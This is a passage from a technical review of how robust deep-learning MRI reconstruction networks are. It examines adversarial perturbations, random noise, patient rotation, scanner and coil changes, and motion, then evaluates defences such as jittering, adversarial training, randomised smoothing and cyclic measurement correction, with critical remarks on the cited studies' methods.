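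Genzel and colleagues reported that the diagnostically important central part of the knee stayed largely intact at similar noise levels. Their attack maximised error over the whole image, so it would not concentrate on a ligament if changes elsewhere caused more total error. Severe local damage may also barely raise the whole-image error. Suppose a box covers 40 by 40 pixels, about 1.6% of a 320 by 320 image, and has average brightness. A change confined to the box, with an ℓ2 norm equal to 4% of the whole image's, alters the box by 32%. If the reconstruction already had an unrelated error of 8.2%, as Genzel and colleagues' U-Net did, its total error would rise only to about 9.1%.

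The two studies also differ in their measurements and training. Genzel and colleagues simulated single-coil measurements along radial lines and trained their networks with added noise, whereas Morshuis and colleagues used parallel lines from several coils and standard training. But when Morshuis and colleagues compared the two targets on their own networks, attacks on the boxes around lesions damaged the lesions much more than attacks on the whole image did. The choice of target therefore explains at least part of the difference in results, and a network that withstands a whole-image attack may still fail when the attack targets a lesion.

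### Drawing a line that is not there

An attack can also aim for a particular false structure. Buğday and colleagues took a network's normal reconstruction, drew a short white line in the middle, and used the result as the target image t. They then looked for the perturbation e that

minimises ‖m ⊙ (Rec(y + e) − t)‖² / |m| + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (Rec(y + e) − Rec(y))‖² / |1 − m|

The mask m is 1 on the line and 0 elsewhere, and |m| is the number of pixels in the line. The first part of the objective is small when the line appears, and the second is small when the rest of the image stays the same.

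The attack ran for 150 steps, changed only the real part of each k-space value, and allowed no change larger than 10⁻⁶. Raw k-space values can also be very small, so this limit alone doesn't show how large the perturbation is. The change in the zero-filled image is more informative. The table compares images with and without the perturbation, both after zero-filling (input) and after the network (output).

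| Network | Data | PSNR in dB, input → output | NRMSE, input → output | SSIM, input → output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | knee, single-coil | 55.6 → 34.2 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| U-Net | knee, multi-coil | 50.4 → 28.5 | 0.02 → 0.23 | 1.00 → 0.82 |
| U-Net | brain, multi-coil | 61.7 → 26.0 | 0.01 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet | knee, multi-coil | 50.7 → 31.7 | 0.02 → 0.42 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
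| E2E-VarNet | brain, multi-coil | 60.1 → 41.7 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.98 |

The output scores reflect both the intended line and any unintended damage. SSIM is an average over small windows, and a short line touches only a few of them, so the line alone cannot explain a fall to 0.82 or 0.68. The U-Net's multi-coil images must have changed in many other places. Buğday and colleagues saw this in their examples, where the shape of the knee joint changed and false sulci appeared in the brain. The E2E-VarNet's SSIM of 0.98 on brains would fit a mostly local change.

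Buğday and colleagues regard the attack as successful because the objective almost always fell to about 10⁻⁸ or less. But a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10⁻⁴, which is negligible only if the pixel values are much larger, and the large output changes in the table suggest that they were not. The paper does not report the percentage of images in which the line became visible, which would be a clearer measure. No independent radiologist judged the images, so the claim that the false structures could mislead a doctor rests on the researchers' own assessment.

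The printed algorithm also contains a step that could invalidate the results. Before each reconstruction, it clips the real part of every k-space value to between 0 and 1, which would set the many negative real parts to zero. If those carry about a quarter of the signal's energy, clipping changes the measurements by about 50% (√0.25), far more than the perturbation itself does.

The zero-filled images in the table cannot have included such a change, because their input scores are nearly perfect. If the experiments never clipped the data, the scores are unaffected. If clipping affected only the search, the attack was probably weaker than it could have been. If it affected the output images but not the input images, much of the apparent damage could come from clipping. The released code should show which of these happened, so anyone who relies on the scores should check it.

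### Detection by comparison with total variation

Buğday and colleagues also tested whether comparison with a classical reconstruction could reveal the false structures. They reconstructed the same measurements with the network and with total variation, then computed the PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM between the two images. If the attack added false structures only to the network's image, the two images should differ more after the attack than before it.

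The scores with and without the attack overlapped almost completely. Only the U-Net's SSIM scores on brain scans overlapped less, but still too much for reliable detection.

One likely reason the test failed is that the two methods already produce quite different images from clean data, so a false line adds little to a whole-image difference that includes noise, texture and blur. Total variation may also have reproduced some of the false structures. Alaifari and colleagues showed that attacks designed for total variation can cause local artefacts in its images. Comparing the two images only around the inserted line would help distinguish these explanations. The failed test rules out a simple alarm based on whole-image scores, but a local comparison might still work.

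### Whether noise alone could cause such errors

Buğday and colleagues conclude that noise alone can easily cause hallucinations in practice, but they did not test random noise of the same size as their perturbations. Morshuis and colleagues argue more cautiously that noise similar to their perturbations could plausibly occur in practice, because the background noise they measured in their scans was about as large.

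Random noise typically does less harm than an attack of the same size, because the attack points in a carefully chosen direction. A single-coil scan at R = 4 has about 25,600 complex samples, or 51,200 real numbers, so a random perturbation typically has only 1/√51,200, or about 0.4%, of its length along any one direction. If a single direction caused the damage and the network responded in proportion, random noise would have to be more than 200 times larger than the attack to have the same typical effect.

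This calculation shows why a successful attack is weak evidence of how often random noise would cause the same error. It does not prove that random noise is safe, because a real network may have many harmful directions and its response may not be proportional to the perturbation. A direct test would be to reconstruct each scan many times, adding fresh random noise each time, and compare the rate of false or missing structures with the rate under attack.

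Some scanner disturbances are more structured than random noise. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* proposes a defence that needs no retraining and also models impulse noise, which consists of brief spikes in the raw data. These spikes are related to the herringbone patterns that sometimes cover an MRI image. Their energy is concentrated in a few samples, so a calculation for evenly spread noise does not apply to them.

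## Random noise, patient position and scanner changes

Adversarial tests matter to patients only if ordinary scanning can cause similar errors. The argument that it can has three steps:

1. Some small changes to the measurements cause serious errors in the image.
2. These changes are no larger than the noise in an ordinary scan.
3. Ordinary scanning may therefore cause such errors.

Attacks on fastMRI scans have shown that such changes exist, and Morshuis and colleagues found that the background noise in their scans was about as large as their perturbations. But the conclusion also assumes that ordinary noise has a reasonable chance of taking a harmful form. Such a form might almost never arise by chance, even if an attack can find it by searching.

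### The missing attacker

The usual objection to adversarial tests is that a scanner has no attacker. Genzel and colleagues accept this and consider random disturbances more relevant in practice. They still find it reassuring to know "the limits of what could go wrong in principle". Darestani and colleagues reply to the objection that the worst case sets an upper limit on the harm from any disturbance of the same size.

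That reply is correct, but the limit on harm guarantees less than it seems to. It holds only if the search finds the true worst case, which it may not. It does not cover larger disturbances, and some ordinary ones are much larger than the perturbations in these studies. It also does not show how often the harm occurs.

### Equal size does not mean equal probability

An attack perturbs the measurements in a harmful direction, whereas random noise has only a small component along any one direction. In the main fastMRI experiment of Genzel and colleagues, each image's measurements consisted of 34,356 real numbers, so this component is typically 1/√34,356, or about 1/185, of the noise's total length.

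The component follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/185 of the total length. A component of at least 5% of the total length is more than nine standard deviations from zero and has a probability of about 2 in 10²⁰. If only one direction were harmful, noise as large as the attack would practically never do comparable damage.

However, a network may have many harmful directions. If k perpendicular directions are harmful, the part of the noise that lies in their span typically has √(k/34,356) of the total magnitude. This is about 5% for 100 harmful directions and about 32% if one direction in ten is harmful. The calculation alone does not show how dangerous random noise is, because nobody knows k.

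Genzel and colleagues measured the effect directly by adding random Gaussian noise of the same size as their attacks. The table shows the average error on 30 knee images, as a percentage of the size of the true image.

| Method | No noise | 2.5% random noise | 2.5% adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39 | 8.65 | 12.96 |
| U-Net | 8.18 | 8.27 | 9.84 |
| Tiramisu | 7.97 | 8.07 | 10.16 |
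| Unrolled network | 7.08 | 7.22 | 9.20 |

Random noise lowered SSIM by at most 0.01 and raised the error by less than 0.3 percentage points for every method, compared with 1.7 to 4.6 points for the attacks. Total variation also showed a large gap between random and adversarial noise, as it did on the drawn ellipses.

These increases understate the effect of random noise, because unrelated errors add as squares. For the unrolled network, the noise added an error of about √(7.22² − 7.08²) ≈ 1.4%. The attack added about 2.1% if its error lined up with the existing one, and 5.9% if the two were unrelated. The attack was therefore perhaps 1.5 to 4 times as harmful as random noise, not 185 times. This suggests that the network responds to perturbations in many directions, but only mildly to most. The form of the error also matters, because faint grain across the whole image is less misleading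 than a false blood vessel with the same total error.

### Could one unlucky scan be much worse?

Genzel and colleagues tested one knee image with 50 different draws of random noise and found almost no variation in the error. But 50 draws are too few to rule out a severe failure that occurs once in a thousand scans, and an average error can hide such failures.

A theorem about Gaussian noise can, if the method is stable enough. If L is again the method's Lipschitz constant and the noise in each real number has a standard deviation of σ, then

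P(error ≥ average error + t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2L²σ²))

Noise with a total size of 2.5% has σ = 2.5% / 185 ≈ 0.0135%. If L is 10, the chance that one scan's error exceeds the average by a percentage point is at most about one in a trillion (treating the image and its measurements as equally large). If L is 100, that limit rises to 76%, which is too high to be useful. The theorem holds for any number of harmful directions, but applying it requires a guaranteed upper limit on L, and attacks give only a lower limit.

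The reassuring results also come from favourable conditions. Genzel and colleagues trained their networks with random noise, simulated a single coil, and started from measurements without scanner noise. Their results hardly changed when they replaced Gaussian noise with two other kinds of random noise, but they tested this only on simple one-dimensional signals, and both kinds still affected each measurement independently. Noordman, Yakar and colleagues (2023), in *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction*, point out that real k-space noise accumulates from various sources around the scanner and does not follow a simple normal distribution.

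### Noisier scans than those in training

*Evaluation of the robustness of learned MR image reconstruction to systematic deviations* (Johnson, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) tested the finalists of the 2019 fastMRI challenge on altered scans. The teams reran their networks without retraining them. For the noise test, Johnson and colleagues estimated the scanner's noise from a slice with no anatomy, then added Gaussian noise at half that level or the same level to the raw data of a fat-suppressed knee scan.

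If their estimate of the original noise was accurate, the added noise reduced the signal-to-noise ratio only to about 89% and 71% of its original value, not to two thirds and one half as they state, because the variances of independent noise add, not the standard deviations. The test may therefore have been milder than they describe.

The networks still produced over-smoothed images. A network learns from its training scans how much fluctuation to treat as noise, and when a new scan is noisier than those, the network may remove faint anatomy along with the noise. Johnson and colleagues also drew squares and fine grids into an image and simulated new measurements from it. All the networks blurred the squares, and at R = 8 the grids almost disappeared.

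The paper shows example images but includes no table of errors and no classical method. Compressed sensing might smooth the same details, since its penalty weight also depends on the expected noise. The clearest result for random noise on raw patient data is a loss of detail. Johnson and colleagues did not report that the added noise created false anatomy or changed a diagnosis.

### Patient position and the choice of lines

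A patient's position varies between examinations. To imitate this, Morshuis and colleagues rotated existing fastMRI knee scans by up to 5° in either direction in 0.1° steps. They undersampled each rotated scan, reconstructed it and rotated the result back. From the 101 angles, they chose the one that caused the largest error inside the box around a labelled lesion.

Rotation did less damage than adversarial noise, which is unsurprising because the search could adjust only one number instead of thousands. However, in the knee examined most closely, SSIM dropped substantially over a range of angles. At R = 8 and −4.9°, the U-Net blurred the anterior cruciate ligament so much that a doctor might diagnose a tear instead of a mild sprain. The same rotation hardly changed the fully sampled image, so turning the image by computer did not cause the blur.

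The probability argument is weaker here than for noise, because the angle is a single number and any value within a few degrees is plausible for a real patient. If a tenth of the plausible angles cause a serious error, about a tenth of such patients could be affected. Morshuis and colleagues did not estimate this share across patients, and their example shows the worst angle they found.

Part of the problem may come from the sampling rather than the network. When the patient turns, the signal in k-space turns by the same angle, but the scanner still measures the same lines. On a 320 by 320 grid, a turn of 4.9° moves the signal at the outer edge by about 14 lines. At R = 8, the scanner measures only about the central 13 lines without gaps. Detail inside this band at one angle can therefore fall into the gaps at another. A classical method would lose the same measurements, but Morshuis and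 colleagues did not test one.

Johnson and colleagues found more direct evidence that the choice of lines matters. For two knees in which entries to the 2019 challenge had lost or weakened an abnormality, they drew a new random set of lines at the same acceleration. The abnormality became more visible at R = 4, and a meniscal tear became much clearer at R = 8. The networks had not changed, so the original choice of lines was at least partly responsible for the errors.

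They chose these knees because the original lines had worked badly, so almost any new set was likely to do better, and the result does not show that the new lines are better in general. It does show that whether a tear is visible can depend on a random choice unrelated to the patient. Drawing many sets of lines for many patients would show how often this happens.

### Different receiver coils

Scanners also differ in the number and arrangement of their coils. Johnson and colleagues mathematically combined the signals of 15 coils into 10 and then 5, and image quality changed very little for most networks. The exception was an entry from Amsterdam that treated each coil's image as a separate input and did not use sensitivity maps. Heckel and colleagues summarise the study as showing that many networks were sensitive to changes in the data, but changing the number of coils mostly had little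 effect.

Combining coil signals in software preserves most of their information, so it is an easier test than using a different coil. In *Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction Challenge*, Beauferris, Teuwen and colleagues (2022) used real scans from two coil arrays on the same model of GE scanner. Teams trained their models on 12-channel brain scans, then reconstructed both 12-channel and 32-channel scans at R = 5 and R = 10.

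The networks scored higher on the unfamiliar 32-channel data, but the images looked worse. A high score alone therefore does not show that a network has adapted to a new scanner. The comparison cannot show whether lesions would disappear, because the volunteers were presumed healthy and only one observer inspected the images.

*UEPS* (2026) identifies one way a new coil or scanner can cause reconstruction errors. The network's learned estimates of the coil sensitivities become less reliable on unfamiliar data, and the errors can spread through the later steps that use them. A version that reconstructed each coil's image separately did about as well on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data, which supports this explanation.

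### Different anatomy and contrast

Darestani and colleagues tested whether classical methods are more robust to unfamiliar scans. They trained the U-Net and the E2E-VarNet on fastMRI knees, and tuned compressed sensing and the untrained ConvDecoder on the same data. They then tested all four on 18 knee scans from Stanford. These scans had slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, more noise and a different k-space resolution.

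Every method did worse on the Stanford scans, with similar drops in SSIM. The methods that did best on fastMRI usually also did best on the Stanford data. Darestani and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on knees and tested on brains, and vice versa.

The change affected even compressed sensing, because Darestani and colleagues had tuned its penalty weight on the original scans. But the tuning may not explain the whole drop. Noisier scans with thinner slices are harder to reconstruct even with the right settings, so the Stanford test doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar scans from the effect of harder ones.

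To study difficulty separately, they used i-RIM to reconstruct 995 fastMRI knee images and selected the 100 with the lowest SSIM. The other four methods also did worse on these images, again by similar amounts. The difficult images seem to contain more fine detail, much of which lies in the outer part of k-space where the scanner skips lines.

Methods with similar average drops can fail in different ways. After training on knees, the U-Net and the E2E-VarNet left aliasing in some brain images. Compressed sensing left aliasing with or without a change of anatomy, while ConvDecoder was more stable. Darestani and colleagues also had to increase the resolution of the Stanford data for the E2E-VarNet, which was especially sensitive to the change. A hospital that used the network without this correction would get worse results than their comparison suggests.

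*Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reported a less favourable result for learned methods when it moved from ordinary fastMRI knee scans to fat-suppressed ones. The reconstructions from a variational network, a kind of unrolled network, got worse even with its usual sampling pattern. Another learned method, DJS, did worse on average than zero-filling, producing some plausible images and others with severe artefacts. Total variation continued to work well, although a new learned method beat it by about 0.45 dB on average.

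This result contradicts a general rule that trained and classical methods degrade equally. However, the journal version lists 30 fat-suppressed scans for validation in addition to 69 for testing. If the researchers tuned total variation on the validation scans, it was already adjusted to this contrast, while the trained networks were not. Total variation would still have a practical advantage, because adjusting one weight takes far less data than retraining a network. Darestani and colleagues also tested different methods and a different type of change, so both results can be right.

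### A different make of scanner

The 2020 fastMRI challenge included a transfer track, in which teams trained networks only on Siemens brain scans and then used them to reconstruct GE and Philips scans at R = 4. Many networks did reasonably well on the Philips data but poorly on the GE data.

The main cause was that the GE scanner, unlike the Siemens and Philips ones, had removed the extra samples from its raw data. These samples lie along each line of k-space and make the image wider than the doctor needs. Muckley and colleagues report that removing them can lower SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if nobody adjusts the network. For comparison, the four best entries on familiar R = 4 scans scored between 0.955 and 0.965.

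The contrast also differed, because the GE scanner used another version of FLAIR, a common type of brain scan that darkens fluid. Some reconstructions of GE scans contained visible aliasing, and all three finalists blurred the images. Six radiologists judged six cases from each finalist, and several said none of the images in the transfer track would be acceptable for clinical use.

This failure occurred without carefully chosen noise and was far more severe than the effect of random noise in Genzel and colleagues' experiments. It was also easier to notice and prevent. Software can check whether the extra samples are present, and the winning team converted all data to a consistent format before reconstruction. Muckley and colleagues did not compare the entries with a classical method such as GRAPPA, which might have adapted more easily because it calculates its weights from the patient's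 own scan.

Serious errors also occurred without any change of scanner. In one Siemens brain scan at R = 4, two of the three finalists produced false vessels near a spot where the tissue had distorted the magnetic field. In other cases, networks made an abnormality look like a normal groove or vessel. Images with such errors had high SSIM scores. At R = 8, some radiologists again said none of the reconstructions would be acceptable.

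*Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) tests transfer far more broadly than the 2020 challenge did. It assembles 14 raw multi-coil datasets from scanners with field strengths between 0.3 and 7 tesla. Its standard supervised networks train only on fastMRI brain scans, so the other 13 datasets test them on unfamiliar hardware, anatomy or scan settings.

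### Movement during the scan

The rotation test imitates a patient who lies at a different angle but keeps still. Movement during the scan is a different problem, because the scanner records some lines before the patient moves and others afterwards. If the patient has shifted by d pixels when the scanner records line k, counted from the centre, that line changes from y to

y · exp(−2πikd / N)

where N is the number of lines and i is the imaginary unit. If every line had the same shift, the image would simply move. The damage comes from combining lines that describe different positions.

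A small movement can change the measurements a lot. With N = 320, a shift of one pixel changes line 16 by about 31% of its size and reverses the sign of the outermost line. The outer lines are weak, so the relative change to the whole scan is smaller than these figures, but it can still exceed the 2.5% limit used in the attacks on knee scans. The results of those attacks therefore don't put an upper limit on the harm movement can cause.

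Movement can also leave a structured pattern. Safari, Eidex and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction*, explain that regular movement, such as breathing, produces ghost copies of the anatomy, while irregular movement produces something more like diffuse noise. They cite estimates that 15 to 20% of brain and nerve imaging examinations need repeat scans. A network trained only on still patients has not learned to treat ghosts as errors, and might sharpen them into plausible structures. Measuring this risk would require comparing learned and classical reconstructions of the same moving patients.

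Reconstruction software can also estimate the patient's movement. *MotionDPS* (Ortiz-Gonzalez, Kobler and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to estimate the image, the movement and the coil sensitivities together. In tests on brain scans with simulated and real movement, it produced better images than existing classical and learned corrections, particularly when movement was severe and acceleration high. Accelerated scans remain difficult because the software has to estimate both the image and the movement from incomplete data.

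Faster scanning also gives patients less time to move. *Respiratory Motion Management in Abdominal MRI* (2026) describes shorter scans as one of the most effective ways to reduce motion artefacts, and notes that hospitals already use learned reconstruction widely for this purpose. A network that handles each movement worse than a classical method could therefore still lead to fewer spoiled examinations, a benefit that a retrospective test cannot measure.

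### Which ordinary changes have caused serious errors

The table sets out the evidence from raw scans for changes that could affect a diagnosis.

| Ordinary change | Most serious reported effect | Comparison with a classical method |
|---|---|---|
| More random noise | over-smoothed knee images | none |
| Patient at a different angle | mild ligament sprain that could pass for a tear | none |
| Different random set of lines | meniscal tear unclear with one set and much clearer with another | none |
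| Different make of scanner | aliasing, and images that several radiologists rejected | none |
| Different anatomy or contrast | aliasing or severe artefacts | similar drop in one study, smaller in another |

The evidence is strongest for a change of scanner, because several radiologists independently rejected the images and the GE scans came from a real machine. The choice of sampled lines also affected how a real tear appeared, but that case was selected for its poor result. The rotation example relied on a simulated turn and a search for the worst angle. None of these studies gives the rate of wrong diagnoses in routine practice.

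There is the least evidence of serious errors from random noise, although it most resembles adversarial perturbations. The success of adversarial attacks is therefore not enough to show that ordinary disturbances of the same size put patients at risk. Ordinary scanning can still produce errors that affect a diagnosis, but the documented cases come mainly from unfamiliar data and missing measurements. A network that passes every test with small perturbations could still fail on scans from another manufacturer's machine.

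## Defences and what they cost

A defence succeeds if it limits the damage from attacks designed with full knowledge of it, with little loss of quality in clean scans and small lesions. Stability alone is not enough, because a network that returned the same grey image for every patient would be perfectly stable. A defence can also resist perturbations designed for the undefended network but fail against those designed to defeat it. Some loss of detail is hard to avoid, as with the Tikhonov penalty in the two-pixel example.

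### Jittering

Jittering adds fresh random noise w to the measurements each time the network sees a training scan. Training then minimises the average of

‖Rec(y + w) − x‖²

so the network learns not to rely completely on exact measured values. Genzel and colleagues compared networks trained with and without jittering on handwritten digits and simulated CT scans, and found that jittering made them more robust. They used it for all the networks in their main MRI experiments, so the knee results do not show how much of the stability came from it.

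Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) proved in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* that adding random noise during training, called jittering, can protect against a carefully chosen perturbation in a simple case. They considered denoising, where the measurements are the full image plus noise, and assumed that all images lie in a known high-dimensional subspace. Among symmetric linear methods, the one with the smallest worst-case error discards everything outside the subspace and multiplies the rest by a factor α below 1. Jittering leads to the same method if its noise level suits the size of the attack.

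Their formulas also show how much protection reduces accuracy on unattacked data. Suppose the image has an energy (squared size) of 1 and the ordinary noise inside the subspace has an energy of 0.04. Without an attack, the best α is 0.96. Protecting against perturbations 17% as large as the image lowers α to 0.93 and raises the mean squared error on unattacked data by 3%. Protecting against perturbations 55% as large as the image lowers α to 0.84 and raises that error by 41%.

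MRI is harder because the scanner records some changes in the image more strongly than others. A linear method trained with jittering multiplies the measurement along a direction with singular value σ by σ/(σ² + μ), which is the Tikhonov formula. Here μ grows with the added noise and is the same for every direction. According to a conjecture that Krainovic and colleagues supported with simulations, the method with the lowest worst-case error treats the directions slightly differently unless their singular values are all equal. These singular values describe only the images in the subspace, so they can differ even with a single coil.

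Krainovic and colleagues' experiments agree with their theory. They trained small U-Nets on emulated single-coil fastMRI knee data at R = 4 and attacked each one with perturbations of up to about 17% of the measurements. Jittering, which adds random noise to the inputs during training, made the U-Net much more robust than ordinary training did, but less robust than training on worst-case perturbations. It also tended to produce smoother images, which could obscure thin tears. The noise level has to match the expected attack, and they chose it by testing many levels on validation data.

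Researchers have concluded that the slight noise in real training data already makes networks somewhat more robust. This may not apply to retrospectively undersampled scans, where the inverse crime cancels out the noise.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the worst perturbation that a search can find. It chooses the network weights θ that

minimise the average over training scans of max ‖Rec_θ(y + e) − x‖² subject to ‖e‖ ≤ ε

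In adversarial training, every training step begins with an attack on the current network. Krainovic and colleagues used three search steps per attack and needed 9.7 hours of computing to train a network to denoise photographs, compared with 3.0 hours for jittering or ordinary training.

Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, avoided the repeated search for perturbations by training a second network to generate them. They tested this on compressed sensing of handwritten digits and photographs of faces, not on MRI scans. Generated perturbations often do less damage than those found by a step-by-step search, so a network trained on them may be less robust to a strong attack.

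Jia, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations*, used raw 15-coil fastMRI knee scans and the unrolled network MoDL. They also trained a version of MoDL on images that they rotated by 180°, partly blanked out (cutout) or combined with a patch from another image (cutmix). The table gives NMSE and SSIM.

| Training | Clean scans | Adversarial noise | Transformed images |
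|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0013 / 0.944 | 0.495 / 0.439 | 0.682 / 0.758 |
| Adversarial | 0.0027 / 0.896 | 0.005 / 0.822 | 0.129 / 0.793 |
| Adversarial with transformations | 0.0030 / 0.892 | 0.006 / 0.814 | 0.021 / 0.837 |

Adversarial training removed most of the damage from the attack, but it doubled the squared error on clean scans and lowered their SSIM by 0.05. That drop is more than three times the 0.014 SSIM advantage of the E2E-VarNet over a plain U-Net on fastMRI brains at R = 4. A hospital that adopted this defence would get worse images for every patient in order to protect against a perturbation that might never occur.

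The benefit may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Jia and colleagues' formula for the perturbation contains the normally trained network. If they used the same perturbations to test the other two networks, they measured only how well the attack transfers, and an attack aimed directly at those networks could do more harm.

The results on transformed images give little evidence of how well reconstruction would work for a patient who lies at a different angle. Jia and colleagues transformed the zero-filled image, but their formulas do not transform the coil sensitivities to match. The data-consistency step would then compare a rotated knee with coils in their original positions. No scanner would produce such an input, and the mismatch could explain much of the ordinary network's failure.

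A defence against one kind of change may not protect against another. When Calivá and colleagues trained networks on small inserted features, the networks became much better at recovering those features but hardly any better at recovering real lesions.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs a trained network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. For an image classifier, this certifies that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label.

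Randomized smoothing averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of its input. It can certify a classifier's label, but a reconstruction has no label to certify. Krainovic and colleagues point out that smoothing leaves a linear method unchanged, because the added noise averages out. Smoothing can help when the output is bounded. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1 and the smoothing noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, a perturbation e can change a pixel of the averaged image by at most about 0.4‖e‖/s, for any network.

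This guarantee is too weak for MRI. A single-coil scan at R = 4 has about 51,200 real measurements, so the smoothing noise has a total size of about 226s. The theorem guarantees that no pixel changes by more than 0.1 only if the perturbation is no larger than 0.25s, or about 1/900 of the smoothing noise. For a perturbation as large as the smoothing noise, the bound on the change in a pixel is 90, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. A smoothed network may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

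*SMUG* (2023), whose name stands for smoothed unrolling, reports that smoothing the whole reconstruction was ineffective for MRI and proposes smoothing only the learned part of each step. If D is the network that cleans up the image, the next estimate is the x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − average of D(xₙ + w)‖²

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, extended the method from MoDL to other unrolled networks, including the E2E-VarNet. They first trained the denoiser D to remove noise from full-scan images, then trained the whole system with an added penalty that keeps D's output on each noisy estimate close to its output on the reference image.

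Liang and colleagues also derive conditions under which a version built on MoDL is robust to perturbations. Such a result can limit how much the image changes when the measurements change, but it does not guarantee that the image reconstructed from unperturbed measurements was correct, so a lesion missing from that image can stay missing.

SMUG also leaves the data-consistency step unchanged, although Zhang and colleagues traced the artefacts in a similar network mainly to that step. Smoothing could not have helped there, because the step is linear.

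### Correcting the measurements without retraining

*Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, which Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, leaves the network alone and tries to undo the perturbation. It uses a property called cyclic measurement consistency, which the software checks as follows:

1. Reconstruct an image from the measurements.
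2. Simulate a new scan of that image, with the same central lines but the other lines shifted by one position, and add a little noise.
3. Reconstruct a second image from the simulated scan.
4. Calculate what the original scan would have measured from the second image, and compare this with the actual measurements.

On a clean scan, the two sets of measurements should nearly match. Under attack, an unrolled network's data-consistency steps keep its image close to the measured lines, so most of the damage ends up in the lines the scanner skipped. The shifted mask samples some of those damaged lines, so the second image is wrong at the lines the scanner measured, and comparing it with the real measurements reveals the attack.

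To repair the scan, the software looks for corrected measurements y′ that

minimise the average over shifted masks of ‖y′ − A Rec(A_shift Rec(y′) + n)‖

where A_shift is the forward operator with a shifted mask and n is the added noise. The correction can change each pixel of the zero-filled image by no more than the assumed strength of the attack. The search is projected gradient descent, the same procedure as the attack but in the opposite direction. At R = 4 it uses three shifted masks.

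Saberi and colleagues tested the method on raw fastMRI scans at R = 4, with 15 coils for knees and 20 for brains. All the defences in the table used MoDL, and the attacks changed each pixel of the zero-filled image by up to 1% or 2% of the brightness range. The table gives PSNR (in dB) and SSIM.

| Defence | Knees, 1% attack | Knees, 2% attack | Brains, 1% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 0.49 | – | – |
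| SMUG | 28.2 / 0.79 | 21.9 / 0.61 | 29.7 / 0.84 |
| Smoothing of the whole network | 30.7 / 0.86 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 34.0 / 0.92 | 30.9 / 0.88 | 34.0 / 0.91 |
| Cyclic correction | 35.1 / 0.92 | 33.3 / 0.91 | 36.4 / 0.95 |
| Cyclic correction and adversarial training | 36.6 / 0.94 | 33.4 / 0.93 | 35.6 / 0.94 |

Cyclic correction did slightly better than adversarial training at a perturbation strength of 1% and clearly better at 2%, which the adversarially trained network had not been trained to handle. That network also blurred its images. Smoothing the whole network scored higher than SMUG, even though SMUG was invented to improve on it. However, Saberi and colleagues tuned the noise for whole-network smoothing on these data and apparently tested it on perturbations designed for the unsmoothed network, so attacking the smoothed network directly might reverse the order.

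The ranking also depends on the attack and the mask. Under a weaker, one-step attack on brain scans, SMUG and cyclic correction both reached 36.2 dB, so that test alone would not have revealed SMUG's weakness. With randomly rather than evenly spaced sampling lines, adversarial training scored 32.2 dB and cyclic correction 31.8 dB. Cyclic correction also recovered less of the lost quality for the E2E-VarNet, raising its PSNR under attack from 24.2 to only 29.5 dB.

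In a hospital, nobody would know the strength of a disturbance in advance. A blind version therefore starts with a generous limit of 4% and tightens it until the mismatch stops falling. Its result on knees was only slightly lower, at 34.7 dB instead of 35.1 dB. When the attack changed k-space directly, by 5% of the size of the measurements, the blind version reached 33.7 dB, compared with 34.2 dB when the attack was known.

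Saberi and colleagues also simulated electrical spikes by changing 25 randomly placed k-space samples. The correction restored those images to 33.2 dB. The attack still set the height of each spike, so the test does not show how often real spikes would harm reconstruction.

### An attacker who knows about the correction

Saberi and colleagues tested the correction against an informed attacker by searching for perturbations that both damage the undefended network's image and leave a large mismatch after the correction. They simulated up to 100 steps of the correction inside the attack, which took so much computation that they used only 75 knee slices. When the correction ran until it converged, PSNR was 34.7 dB under the ordinary attack and 34.0 dB under the strongest informed one. Stopping the correction after ten steps left it much more vulnerable, with a PSNR of 29.5 dB under an attack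 designed for ten steps.

This test is more demanding than those used for most defences in this literature, but it is not conclusive. The attack did not directly maximise the error in the final, corrected image. Its objective also favoured perturbations that cause a large mismatch, but one that produces a wrong image with hardly any mismatch may be more dangerous.

An attack could satisfy the consistency check even if the first reconstruction is wrong, although Saberi and colleagues argue that it can't. Suppose a perturbation removes a small lesion from the reconstruction of an otherwise normal knee. The simulated scans then come from a knee without a lesion, and the network can reconstruct that same knee from each of them. If the lesion barely affected the original measurements, the mismatch stays small and the software has nothing to correct. An attack aimed at labelled lesions would test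 this directly.

### The price on clean scans and in time

The correction can at best restore what the network would have produced from clean data. On a clean scan, the mismatch starts near its minimum. Saberi and colleagues report that the search then effectively stops after one step without harming the image. They support this with example images but no table of scores, so a small average loss of quality, or an occasional large one, could have gone unnoticed.

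The correction adds time mainly to perturbed scans. Reconstruction with it took 6.78 minutes and 21.3 GB of memory, compared with 0.04 minutes and 0.7 GB for the adversarially trained network. If the figure is for one slice, a knee series of about 35 slices would take four hours when processed one at a time. Saberi and colleagues call their method more efficient overall because it avoids adversarial training, which took about 1,200 minutes. But the extra reconstruction time would reach that total after about 180 perturbed slices, or five knee series.

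### Training for unfamiliar scans

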